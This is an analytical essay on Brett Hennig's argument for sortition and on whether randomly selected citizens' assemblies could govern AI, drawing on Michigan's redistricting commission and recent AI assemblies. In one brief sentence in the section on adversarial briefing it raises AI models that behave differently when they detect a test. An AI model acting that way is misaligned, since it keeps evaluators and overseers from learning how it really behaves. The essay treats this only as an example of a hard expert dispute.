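# Criticisms of Brett Hennig's case for sortition, applied to AI governance

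## Hennig's proposal and its connection with AI

Brett Hennig is an Australian activist and author who wants to replace elected parliaments with parliaments drawn by lottery. Sortition is the practice of choosing people for a public role by random selection instead of election or appointment. Its most familiar modern form is the citizens' assembly, a group of residents, drawn by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. Political theorists call any such group a deliberative mini-public, whether it has a dozen members or hundreds. Hennig proposes a lottocracy, a political system in which bodies drawn by lottery hold the power that elected legislatures hold now.

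AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Anyone who proposes giving part of this work to bodies chosen by lottery must answer four objections: that the questions are too technical for lay people, that AI changes too fast for deliberation to keep up, that assemblies lack the authority to bind anyone, and that AI companies which pay for assemblies gain legitimacy from them without giving up control.

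### Career and writings

Hennig holds a PhD in astrophysics and has worked as a taxi driver, software engineer and mathematics tutor. In an interview, *Abolish elections to bring back democracy*, he told the journalist Joe Gill that he campaigned for years on refugees, war and climate change, then rose through the ranks of a "supposedly ethical" political party whose careerism disillusioned him. In *Debating Sortition* (2023), a discussion between Hennig, Cristina Lafont and colleagues, he recalls that when he came across the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, he saw it as an answer to several problems of electoral politics.

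The book that followed, *The End of Politicians: Time for a Real Democracy*, came out in March 2017, according to the advance-copy site NetGalley (2017). A TEDx talk in Hungary brought the idea to a much larger audience. In 2019 Hennig contributed a chapter, "Who Needs Elections?", to an academic volume on legislatures chosen by lottery.

Hennig also co-founded the Sortition Foundation, a not-for-profit organisation, after failing to find any group that campaigned for empowered assemblies. It recruits assembly members for paying clients and spends the surplus on campaigning. The Sortition Foundation's *Sortition Services* (2025), a brochure for those clients, reports hundreds of events since 2017 and gives the organisation's aim as permanent and powerful citizens' assemblies. Its current British campaign is the 858 Project, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *The 858 Project* dates to 2025. The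 campaign aims to replace the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK parliament, with a House of Citizens. According to an article for the Fabian Society, members would serve a single term and hold the powers the Lords have now. Hennig therefore has more practical experience of sortition than most theorists, and a professional stake in its reputation.

### The argument for replacing elections

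Hennig argues that elections select an elite, so an elected parliament will not resemble the population. Aristotle, Montesquieu and Rousseau likewise associated elections with aristocracy and lotteries with democracy, and ancient Athens filled most of its political posts by lot. The interview with Gill illustrates the argument with American wealth in 2010, which was about £62,000 for an average family and £930,000 for a member of Congress. Those figures show that legislators differ from voters, but not how legislators behave. For that, Hennig relies on the political scientist Martin Gilens, whose 2012 work found that the United States government did not respond to the preferences of the poor. Gill's article also cites the enormous fortunes of the richest delegates to China's National People's Congress. This example fits the argument poorly because China does not fill the congress through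 competitive elections, so the wealthy evidently enter legislatures by other routes too.

A lottery, by contrast, would produce what Hennig, in *What if we replaced politicians with randomly selected people?*, calls a microcosm of society. Half the members would be women, a few would be rich, and most would be ordinary people. Even if you were not selected, the members would include someone of roughly your age, background and location.

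A parliament that only resembled the population would be no better informed than an opinion poll, and Hennig does not want government by poll or referendum. The members must also have time, information and a good process. Hennig argues that they would then simulate what the whole population would think if everyone could study the question. Experts would be "on tap but not on top", meaning they would be available to inform the members but would have no vote. Hennig has since said that this deliberative stage matters as much as the lottery, perhaps more.

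Hennig points to modern assemblies as evidence that sortition works, above all those in Ireland that preceded the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. He says the record of such assemblies contradicts the common complaint that the average person is too stupid to legislate. When Gill suggested that officials would control the advice reaching a lottery-drawn chamber, however, Hennig conceded that dominance by "civil servants, experts and bureaucrats may be a problem", and added that he had faith in ordinary people's ability to resist it. That faith is a weak answer to Gill's worry, especially for a subject like AI, where a small number of specialists hold most of the knowledge.

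From these premises Hennig concludes that lottery-drawn bodies should hold power. The TEDx talk proposes starting with a citizens' senate as a "Trojan horse" inside government, then replacing elections once the existing system can no longer be patched. In a short piece of fiction, which the blog Equality by Lot excerpted as *The call to abolish elected chambers all together began to spread like wildfire* (2022), citizens' chambers spread through the 2020s, Oregon and California abolish their elected legislatures after a crisis in 2039, and several countries follow by 2050. Hennig grants that lottery-drawn members would make mistakes and that distorting influences would persist, and asks only whether the result would be better than what exists.

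Many supporters of citizens' assemblies accept most of this argument but reject its conclusion. The mildest view is that assemblies should only advise, by studying a question and publishing recommendations, and leave the decision to elected politicians or voters. The Irish cases fit this view at least as well as Hennig's, since the assembly on same-sex marriage led to a referendum in which the whole electorate decided. Two members of a panel that included Hennig also propose different roles for assemblies. The philosopher Cristina Lafont favours assemblies that help the wider public form its opinions, but she thinks giving them the last word would oblige everyone else to defer blindly to a tiny group. The political scientist Samuel Bagg would give randomly chosen citizens real power over narrow oversight tasks, where he thinks powerful interests would find them harder to capture, and would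 keep elections for the rest.

Others would add a chamber drawn by lot alongside the existing elected one, as Gastil and Wright propose in the opening essay of *Legislature by Lot* (2019). Hennig also contributed a chapter, which he describes in a note on the book as a challenge to its premise that sortition should only ever accompany an elected chamber. A French review in La Vie des idées (2019) likewise places Hennig and the sortition advocate Terry Bouricius in disagreement with the editors on this point. Hennig would accept a mixed system as a stage on the way to a parliament without elections.

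### How the lottery works

Jury service is compulsory in many countries, but service in a citizens' assembly is voluntary, which complicates the lottery. In a typical example from Hennig, organisers send about 10,000 invitations to randomly chosen people, and those who reply form a pool of volunteers. The pool is usually skewed, most strongly by education and income, because highly educated people reply far more often. In the UK, organisers send extra letters to poorer areas to offset some of this skew. They then use stratified selection, a second lottery among the volunteers, to correct the remaining skew on traits such as age, gender, geography and some measure of social class. This lottery is constrained so that the result matches the population on those traits.

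The Sortition Foundation uses an even larger ratio, inviting 15,000 households for an assembly of 50. It draws the addresses from a national database, such as Royal Mail's in the UK, and collects demographic details as people respond. It then runs the second lottery and phones the people selected to confirm that they can still attend.

A plain lottery among the volunteers would under-represent groups that are less likely to volunteer. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, illustrate this with an imagined climate assembly of 100 people drawn from 1,000 volunteers. People who are not very concerned about climate change make up 18 per cent of the population but only 5 per cent of the volunteers, so a plain lottery would seat about five of them. Organisers therefore set quotas, in this case between 16 and 20 seats, which give volunteers unequal chances of selection.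 The 50 unconcerned volunteers must fill at least 16 seats, so their average chance is at least 32 per cent, while the other 950 share at most 84 seats and average less than 9 per cent.

How unequal the chances become depends on the selection algorithm, the procedure that turns a pool of volunteers into a panel. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), a *Nature* paper that Hennig co-authored, examined LEGACY, the method the Sortition Foundation had used until then. LEGACY fills the panel one person at a time, each time picking at random among volunteers who seem unlikely to cause a breach of the quotas later. It usually finds a valid panel, but nobody controls the odds it gives each volunteer, and some people with unusual combinations of traits have almost no chance of being selected.

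The replacement, LEXIMIN, keeps the same quotas and assigns a probability to each panel that meets them. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include that person. LEXIMIN sets the panel probabilities to make the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A random draw using these probabilities then picks the panel.

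There are far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, computes the fairest probabilities for those, adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats until no addition helps. The authors compared the two methods on data from ten real assemblies, four of which appear below. The "equal chance" is the number of seats divided by the number of volunteers, which is the chance everyone would have without quotas.

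| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

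The MASS LBP panel is the exception among the ten, because its quotas were loose enough for the older method to do reasonably well. Across all ten, the lowest chance of selection under LEXIMIN ranged from 26 to 65 per cent of the equal chance. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used the algorithm for more than 40 panels.

### People who drop out before the draw

LEXIMIN is fair to volunteers but can do nothing for people who never volunteered. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), posted on Equality by Lot soon after the *Nature* paper appeared, criticised this limit, arguing that the volunteers are usually very unrepresentative and that the quotas only "supposedly" compensate. A quota can guarantee the right number of people without qualifications, but not that those who volunteered think like those who ignored the invitation.

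Sonia Bussu, a scholar of participatory governance, put a fuller version of the objection to Hennig in person. She argued that some people never receive an invitation: people who are homeless, many immigrants and young people, and anyone in transit or missing from the registers that organisers use. Others receive one and bin it because, after long experience of discrimination, they distrust the institution that sent it. Payment removes only some of the barriers. Bussu concluded that sortition as currently practised has a "massive self-selection bias", which excludes the same marginalised people whom elected institutions exclude, and whose voices she most wants to hear. She would go beyond better recruitment and have grassroots and marginalised groups help to design the assemblies themselves.

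Hennig agreed that there were "many practical faults" in how organisers reach people. He said the Sortition Foundation was experimenting with knocking on the doors of people who had been sent an invitation and trying to persuade them to take part, but he admitted that this would still miss homeless people. Door-knocking answers part of Bussu's objection, since a conversation may win over someone who distrusts an official letter, but a lottery of addresses still cannot reach people who have no address. Hennig can still argue, by his comparative standard, that a skewed assembly resembles the public more closely than an elected parliament does. That may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one in his TEDx talk, that an assembly is a microcosm of the public. The idea that an assembly simulates the judgement of the whole population depends on the TEDx claim.

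An assembly on AI would probably skew towards the young, the educated and the technologically confident. Flanigan and colleagues use a panel on AI regulation as their example of bad recruitment, because selecting for technical knowledge would favour these groups over others with just as much at stake. A lottery with quotas for age and education would correct much of this skew. A quota for attitudes to technology could correct more of it, provided enough wary or indifferent people replied to the invitation.

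### Hennig's links with AI

Two projects from 2023 connect Hennig with AI. The Sortition Foundation selected the members of the People's Panel on AI, a small British panel that followed the events around the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023) announced 12 members, and a later account published by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation gives the number as 11. OpenAI (2023) lists Hennig himself among the twelve members of Deliberation at Scale, one of ten teams that received $100,000 grants from the company to develop democratic methods for governing AI. The team built a system in which an AI facilitates small-group discussions over video calls.

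Hennig appears to have published nothing on who should govern AI or how, and recruiting a panel and helping to build a discussion tool do not amount to a position on AI policy. Other advocates of sortition have been more direct. A commentary in Fortune (2023) proposed a global assembly on AI alongside local ones, citing as a precedent the Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected Europeans with an online platform and thousands of public events. Hennig's organisation has experience on that scale, having helped to run an earlier Global Assembly, according to GLOBALCIT's *Hennig, Brett*.

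Critics who doubt that lotteries suit AI are therefore disputing Hennig's general case as applied to AI, and that case fits some AI decisions better than others. A citizens' senate would vote on an AI bill just as it would on a farming bill, so his whole argument would apply. But private companies make many decisions about AI, and Hennig's argument starts from a fault in elections, which companies do not hold. To extend it to a company's rules for its own models, an advocate would need a different starting point, most plausibly that the public never chose the executives who write those rules.

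## Can randomly chosen citizens decide technical and fast-moving questions?

Hennig wants experts to inform a body chosen by lottery without controlling it. Critics can argue that this is impossible when the subject is AI. Decisions about AI depend on facts, such as whether a model can help a novice write malicious software and how reliably its safeguards would prevent that. Lay members cannot check these facts, so they rely on the people who brief them, who may be mistaken or have a stake in the answer. If members cannot detect the error or bias, the briefers in effect make the decision.

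Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on American television in May 2023, "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible." Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted AI companies, rather than policymakers, to set the limits on the technology. If he were right, legislators, judges and most regulators would be as unqualified as a citizens' assembly, because they are non-industry people too. The science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe (2024), in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, replied that if AI is the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt believes, it is too important to leave to technology companies. That is a reason to give outsiders a say, but it doesn't explain how they would learn enough to use it well.

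Samuel Bagg, the political scientist who would confine lotteries to narrow oversight tasks, has a better argument. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, he accepts that most people can handle complex political questions in a well-designed setting. But legislators must weigh each policy against others that compete for the same resources, and he thinks even the most gifted newcomer would need years of training to form independent opinions on all of them. Members without training will adopt the views of whoever they take to be the experts, but training gives the people who design and deliver it "myriad levers for manipulation".

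Changing how long members serve does not solve the problem. Shorter terms make them more dependent on how facilitators frame the issues, while longer terms give them time to form factions, build careers and come to resemble the politicians they replaced. Professional regulators have a similar weakness. Officials who rely on an industry for information often come to favour it by default, which Bagg calls information capture. This is likely in AI because developers hold much of the evidence about their own unreleased models.

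In the TEDx talk, Hennig argues that members would become critical thinkers, that "diversity can trump ability" on the wide range of problems a society faces, and that people act responsibly when they have responsibility. Diversity helps when members bring relevant knowledge. Fifty people from different jobs and neighbourhoods may know more than a minister about how an automated benefits system treats claimants, but they won't know how to test an AI model if none of them has ever done it. Responsibility may make members study harder, but they can still learn a mistake from an adviser, as happened in Michigan.

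### The Michigan redistricting commission

In 2018 Michigan's voters transferred the power to draw electoral districts from the state legislature to a new Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission. Politicians in the legislature had drawn boundaries that favoured their own party. Drawing districts suits randomly chosen citizens unusually well. Even Cristina Lafont, who opposes lottocracy, told the panel recorded by Hennig and colleagues that assemblies could be good at it, because politicians who draw their own districts have a stake in the result.

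Unlike most citizens' assemblies, the commission makes the final decision on its maps. In 2020 the state drew its 13 members at random from more than 9,000 applicants, with places for four Democrats, four Republicans and five independents. They did well on partisan fairness. In *Citizens' Assemblies in Michigan and Beyond*, the philosopher Liz Anderson (2024) recalls that the two parties' votes for the state House were almost equal in 2016, yet Republicans won 16 more seats than Democrats in a chamber of 110. In 2022, under the commission's maps, Democrats won each house by two seats. However, some commission members broke down in tears over their conflicts.

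The maps failed on race. The federal Voting Rights Act bars mapmakers from "cracking" a minority community by scattering it across districts where it will always lose, or "packing" it into a few districts where many of its votes are wasted. The US Constitution also forbids them to sort voters by race without an extremely good reason. To help it follow both rules, the commission hired a political scientist, Lisa Handley, and a voting-rights lawyer, Bruce Adelson. Handley examined 14 statewide elections and reported that Black voters in the Detroit area could elect their preferred candidates in districts where they made up as little as 35 or 40 per cent of adults. Adelson and the commission's general counsel, Julianne Pastula, turned this finding into a target and told members to keep the Black share at roughly 35 to 45 per cent.

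Handley's analysis had a serious gap because it relied almost entirely on general elections. Around Detroit the Democratic candidate nearly always wins those, so the Democratic primary, in which the party's voters choose their candidate, effectively decides who wins. Only one of the 14 elections was a primary, and it was no help because Black voters had shown no clear preference in it. David Becker, a former Justice Department official, had urged the commission seven months earlier to look at primaries.

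Some members had concerns. One asked Handley how to avoid cracking a community while unpacking it, and she recommended a software tool that relied on the same general elections. Another, Douglas Clark, said Detroit residents had told the commission at hearings that they did not want districts stretching into the suburbs. Pastula replied that the Voting Rights Act had to come first. On 13 September 2021 members saved a draft Senate map with three majority-Black districts, and that evening Pastula emailed the chair that she and Adelson were "very concerned and alarmed". Detroit's population is almost 80 per cent Black, but the final maps kept all the disputed districts within the target range except one, which fell below it. Majority-Black districts fell from eleven to seven in the House and from two to none in the Senate, according to an August 2023 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the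 Western District of Michigan.

That December the same court found that the commission had drawn the disputed districts predominantly on the basis of race. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Kethledge (2023) wrote that the experts' target had no support in Supreme Court case law, and that members had followed it with misgivings and despite loud objections from Detroit residents. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order* (2024), thirteen districts were unlawful, seven in the House and six in the Senate.

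The case counts against Schmidt as well as Hennig. Lay members and residents understood enough to raise sound objections, so ignorance was not the main problem. But members gave way to experts they had hired and could have dismissed, and experts can hardly be more "on tap" than that. The mistake came to light because the commission had some 10,000 pages of meeting transcripts and judges could compare the advice with settled law. An AI assembly could publish transcripts too, but there would be much less settled law to check its advisers against.

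### Making experts disagree

Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor who helped draft the 2018 amendment, considers the commission's first round a success overall and blames this failure on its design. In *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy* (2026), he argues that the amendment restrained party insiders but placed no comparable restraint on experts. The commission then hired a single outside voting-rights lawyer and treated its general counsel as the enforcer of that lawyer's advice. Bagenstos considers "on tap, not on top" one of the slogans advocates use to dismiss the problem. He also thinks better technical training would not be enough. He wants members to hear from lawyers who disagree with each other, and to have the confidence to resolve ambiguities themselves, as elected legislators do.

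Bagg proposes something similar for his oversight bodies. Openly partisan advocates would supply most of the information, as in a trial, so that no one could hide an interest by posing as neutral. Michigan's experience supports this idea but also shows that a varied list of speakers is not enough. The commission heard from Becker in February, and Handley presented her figures in September without mentioning how primaries differ from general elections. If the two had debated in front of the members, the dispute would have come down to which election decides who represents Detroit, a question that anyone can follow.

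Some disputes about AI would come down to equally plain questions, such as whether a company tested its model with the safeguards switched off, but others would be harder to judge. If two specialists disagree about whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, members may have little to go on except the specialists' manner and reputation. Someone must also choose the experts, and a company with a stake in the outcome would want to influence that choice. Adversarial briefing is therefore a partial remedy, but it is far better than trusting members to resist a united set of advisers.

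The commission's second attempt went better. In February 2024 it took ten House plans to public hearings in Detroit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in *Agee, Jr. et al v. Benson et al*, 106 of the 174 speakers mentioned one plan favourably, and the next most popular plan had 17 supporters. Anderson, who attributes the original failure to bad legal advice, notes that the redrawn maps passed legal review. The commission was able to correct its mistake, but only after the state had held an election under the unlawful maps.

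Advocates of sortition also point out that elected politicians depend on experts and do not always listen to them. *Citizens' chambers* (2018), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, argues that people who never sought office have nothing to prove and may be more aware of the limits of their knowledge. It adds that some politicians in the United States and Australia dismissed robust climate science while taking money from interests that benefited from the dismissal. Bagg's work partly supports this, since career officials may hope for jobs in the industries they oversee and often share the blind spots of the experts around them.

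However, politicians have resources that an assembly lacks, including staff, years in office and opponents eager to expose their mistakes. An assembly could hire staff from rival camps, but it could not easily create such opponents. A lottery seems better than elections at keeping out people with an interest in the result, but worse at equipping decision-makers to question what experts tell them.

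### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI was a small trial of sortition applied to AI. The Sortition Foundation selected the members, the campaign group Connected by Data organised the panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation and others, and the research company Hopkins Van Mil facilitated the discussions. Members were to give a public verdict on AI, with recommendations for government, industry, universities and civil society.

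Much of the panel members' briefing came from the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes a day on which members attended sessions about the future of work, watched recordings of the summit's working groups reporting their conclusions, and listened to a panel of experts. With so many speakers, no single adviser had as much influence over them as Adelson had over Michigan's commissioners. Four months later, after an event at which three members spoke, Connected by Data (2024) reported that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. Connected by Data was assessing a project it had organised, and it did not report that the panel had changed any decision.

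The panel shows that a group of ordinary people can follow a crowded conference on AI and produce recommendations, but 11 members are too few to show what the British public would conclude after the same exercise. If one adult in ten holds a certain view about AI, the chance that a purely random draw of 11 people includes nobody who holds it is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 per cent. For a panel of 100, the chance is less than one in 30,000. Quotas for age or gender do little to reduce this risk unless the view correlates with those traits.

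The People's Panel also did not show how members would behave under pressure, since a company with a billion-pound product at stake would have had little reason to lobby its 11 members. In the discussion with Hennig and colleagues, Lafont replied to Bagg that deliberative mini-publics have worked well partly because so little depended on them, and that empowered ones would behave very differently.

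### Separating values from facts

Many advocates would avoid the expertise argument by having assemblies settle questions of value, such as which risks a society should accept and for whose benefit, while specialists settle technical ones. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) takes this position but concedes that the two kinds of question can't be completely separated. It adds that randomly selected groups have made good decisions even in highly technical fields, and cites the public dialogues run by Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body.

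The difficulty becomes clear with a question such as how much risk would justify delaying a model's release. In simple terms, a delay is worthwhile if

*reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm > benefits lost by waiting*.

An assembly is well placed to judge how bad a harm would be and how much the lost benefits matter. But how much a delay would reduce the probability of harm is an empirical question. The answer depends, for example, on whether software companies would use the extra time to fix their security flaws, and on whether a rival would release an equally capable model in the meantime.

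Suppose the assembly turns its judgement into a rule that developers must delay any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a major cyberattack within a year. Specialists then estimate the chance for each model. If one team estimates 0.5 per cent and another 3 per cent, the developer can release the model under the first estimate but must delay it under the second, so whoever chooses the team decides whether the model is released. Specialists who dislike the rule could also choose assumptions that put their estimate on whichever side of 1 per cent they prefer.

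Michigan had already divided the work this way. The law set the value, that minority voters should have a fair opportunity to elect the candidates they prefer, and the experts only had to translate it into numbers. The commission went wrong in that translation.

An assembly can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what should happen when specialists disagree. It could require regulators to use the more cautious of two credible estimates, or require developers to prove that a model is safe instead of leaving critics to prove that it is dangerous. These rules settle who should bear the risk of a mistake, and members can judge that without technical training. Someone must still decide which estimates are credible, so questions of value can't be fully separated from questions of fact. Setting such rules still gives the assembly much more influence than stating vague principles would, though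 far less than control over individual releases.

### Whether assemblies can keep up

Even a well-briefed assembly may give its answer too late. Organisers need months to recruit members, brief them, let them deliberate and publish the results, and by then the AI models that members studied may be out of date. If AI began to improve twice as fast, it would advance as much during a six-month assembly as it now does during a year-long one.

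Hurrying the assembly would make the expertise problem worse. In Michigan the pandemic delayed the census data, so members began drawing maps in August 2021 for a deadline of 1 November. Pastula warned the chair by email that the commission was running out of time. Members in a hurry have less time to seek a second opinion and find it harder to resist an adviser who offers a simple numerical target.

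The People's Panel deliberated for a few days around the summit, which shows that lay deliberation on AI need not take months. Those days don't include the time needed to recruit members and plan the sessions. The panel was quick partly because it borrowed much of its programme from a conference others had organised, and partly because it was small, which also made it less representative. A full assembly with careful recruitment and competing experts could hardly move as fast.

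A standing panel would also save time, because organisers could recall members who already knew the basics whenever a new question arose. But the longer members serve, the more they risk becoming the insiders that Bagg describes. Replacing a third of them each year would limit this risk, though organisers would have to train each new group.

Assemblies can also keep their advice from going out of date by choosing questions whose answers change slowly. A recommendation to restrict models above a certain size may be obsolete within a year, as smaller models become as capable. One requiring human review before an automated system refuses someone a benefit will last much longer, because it depends on what people owe one another. New capabilities raise new questions of value, so principles also need revision, but much less often than new models are released. Choosing such questions seems the best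 answer to the speed argument.

Some advocates nonetheless take the shortage of time very seriously. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), writes that with a few years to spare she would want deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly, but that "we may not have that much time". She proposes three tiers that would move at different speeds:

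- AI systems would consult a large part of humanity online and produce a draft set of principles within months.
- People would then deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and revise the draft.
- Local and national assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier results.

This would ensure that some public judgement existed even if events moved faster than the assemblies. The fastest tier is also the most vulnerable to the expertise argument, since AI models would summarise what the public had said. Landemore acknowledges that the people consulted might be unrepresentative and that the models are not neutral. She cites an Economist investigation which found that the values of leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries it examined. Her slower tiers are partly meant to correct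 such distortions, but the first draft would frame their discussions from the start.

Some decisions are too urgent for any of these arrangements. When an AI system malfunctions, engineers may have only hours to find the cause, and the details may be too dangerous to share with a large group. An assembly is also poorly suited to choosing an emergency response, such as whether to shut down a service that hospitals depend on. But it could decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency, and check afterwards whether they stayed within those limits.

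Outside emergencies, slowness may be an advantage. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that deliberation could "slow things down just enough" to produce decisions that are legitimate and take safety into account. On this view, an assembly should not try to match the speed of AI companies, because their speed is part of what the public may want to change. But deliberation slows a company only if the company has to wait for the result before releasing its model, so this defence of slow assemblies works only if they have binding power.

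## Advisory or binding: how much power an AI assembly should have

If an assembly on AI only advises, ministers and companies can ignore its conclusions. Giving it more authority solves that problem but makes its lack of accountability more serious. If its decisions are binding, a few dozen unelected people rule everyone else, and voters cannot remove them.

Several arrangements lie between advisory and binding power. A government can promise to answer every recommendation, or voters can decide in a referendum. An assembly could also have the power to delay a decision but not to stop it. Hennig's campaign for a House of Citizens is an example of this last arrangement, because the new house would inherit the powers of the House of Lords, which can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. His larger aim of replacing elections goes much further.

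### When assemblies only advise

Hennig thinks a purely advisory role gives assemblies too little power. In the discussion recorded by Hennig and colleagues, he said that assemblies' reports on climate and social justice are far more radical than anything he had seen from a government, but that elected chambers then "more or less ignore or gut their proposals".

One of Hennig's examples was the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members, drawn by lot, made 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter" to parliament, voters or the officials who write regulations. He rejected three proposals immediately, and the government and parliament weakened others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of sortition, still says France implemented more than 60 per cent of the proposals. Hennig could accept that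 figure and still object, because it may include proposals that politicians severely weakened before implementing them.

Ireland did better because only voters can amend its constitution. Politicians still chose whether to hold referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion, so the assemblies had no binding power there either. But once the campaigns began, ministers could not quietly drop the proposals, and the whole electorate made the final decision. In 2015 voters approved same-sex marriage and, on the same day, rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, which the same convention had narrowly recommended.

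A referendum therefore avoids both sides of the dilemma, but few AI questions suit one. Voters could decide whether a computer may refuse someone asylum without human review, but they could hardly vote on a testing standard that engineers revise every few months.

Assemblies on AI itself have a shorter record. *The public needs input, and consensus, on how they should shape AI*, a blog post that reproduces a report from the website Democracy Technologies, describes an assembly of 60 randomly selected people that Belgium convened in Brussels during its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. More than 1,000 of the 16,200 people invited registered an interest. The organisers left the scope open, and the members chose six broad areas, including defence, health and the environment.

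The organisers wanted to help shape a European vision of AI and hoped more consultations would follow. The post mentions no promise from any government or EU institution to answer the panel. The European Parliament passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, between the panel's first two weekends, and national governments gave it final approval on 21 May. The panel's report was due four days later, too late to change the Act, and Belgium's presidency had only five weeks left to promote the report.

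Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, gave its assembly the narrower task of advising on how the county government itself should use AI. Journalists had recently found officials in nearby cities using chatbots with few rules. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), at least one city worker in Bellingham had prompted an AI tool to favour one software supplier over another. The city awarded a $2.7 million contract, $1 million more than the losing bid.

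The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly. It also agreed in advance to receive the proposals officially and respond to them, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy. The Herald's editorial board expected the council to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would or would not implement. The organisers posted 15,000 invitations and took about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address.

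Forty residents began work on the weekend of 2 May 2026, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The radio reporter Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, counted 29, so about a quarter may have dropped out. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of an online discussion, still gives 40 members and reports that the assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. Members wanted humans to remain responsible for decisions about people's rights or benefits. They also wanted the county to disclose which AI systems it uses, try new ones in pilot projects and have them checked regularly for errors and bias.

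The council received the report on 8 July and recognised the assembly's work, according to the headline of Richmond (2026), *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. That did not amount to adopting the recommendations, and New America's announcement of the discussion planned for 2 November, with two council members among the speakers, did not mention any that the council had put into effect. Four months is a short time for a council that must hold hearings, so the case does not yet support Hennig's complaint. It was also an easy test, because the council had asked for advice about its own administration, on a subject that one of the sponsoring members considered less polarising than most. An assembly that wanted to restrict AI companies would face much stronger opposition.

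Taiwan shows that an advisory assembly can sometimes overcome it. Scammers were using AI to impersonate Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in online advertisements. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the website of former digital minister Audrey Tang, organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and drew 447 people by lot from those who volunteered. The members met in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day.

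They wanted to make platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, label unsigned advertisements as probable scams and slow down services that refused to comply. Eighty-five per cent of the members agreed, and a law followed with support from several parties. This is an organiser's account of a success, and the issue had obvious victims and few politicians who would defend the scammers. Still, the people who convened the assembly wanted an answer and could turn it into legislation, whereas Belgium's organisers had no bill waiting for their panel's advice.

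### When assemblies decide

Cristina Lafont argues that binding assemblies demand blind deference from the people outside them, because those people take no part in the deliberation, have no formal way to hold the members to account, and have no collective say over which issues the assembly takes up. She concludes that a lottocracy would be undemocratic even if its members were wise and honest.

The numbers support her description of the members as a "tiny few". Snohomish County has more than 870,000 people, according to the website Greene Barrett, so an assembly of 40 has one seat for about every 21,750 residents. If the county held a new assembly every year for fifty years, a resident would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of ever serving, so most people would have to obey assemblies they never sat in.

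People already obey judges they did not elect, but an elected legislature can change the laws that judges apply. It could also take back a power it had delegated to an assembly on AI. Michigan's redistricting commission had the final say over its maps, though courts could still review them. Lafont's objection is therefore much stronger against Hennig's full lottocracy, where no elected body would remain to overrule the members, than against a binding assembly on one AI question.

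Lafont also doubts that binding assemblies would get better results. A law on masks or vaccines fails if the public ignores it, and people who did not take part in the deliberation may see no reason to make sacrifices. This worry matters more for rules about how millions of pupils and employees may use AI models than for a rule that a handful of developers must test their models before release.

Hennig replied that accountability comes from the whole political system, including a free press, civil society, independent courts and civil liberties, and does not depend on elections. He considers a second-term American president accountable, for example, even though that president cannot stand again. Assembly members publish a report, stand behind it in public and give their reasons, which he regards as the main part of accountability. This is a fair answer to the charge that members have "zero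 accountability", though the public still could not remove them.

It is a poor answer to Lafont's remaining point, which is about capture, where a body comes under the control of the interests it should judge independently. She expects members to be easier to capture than politicians, because they hold power only once and a good job could transform their lives. A media owner or a billionaire could win them over without a bribe, by inviting them to a meeting and letting them imagine the career that might follow.

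Suppose an assembly must decide whether outsiders should test every powerful AI model before its release, and one member hopes to work for a developer. That member can argue that the tests would delay new medicines. Other members may sincerely believe the same thing, so the published reasons would not reveal the motive. Journalists can check the claim about medicines but may never hear of a meeting between the member and the developer, and courts can do little if nobody made an explicit offer. AI companies are well placed to influence members this way because they have a lot of money and can offer work to people from many professions. If 100 members were about to approve the tests by 52 votes to 48, a company could defeat them by getting three members to switch sides.

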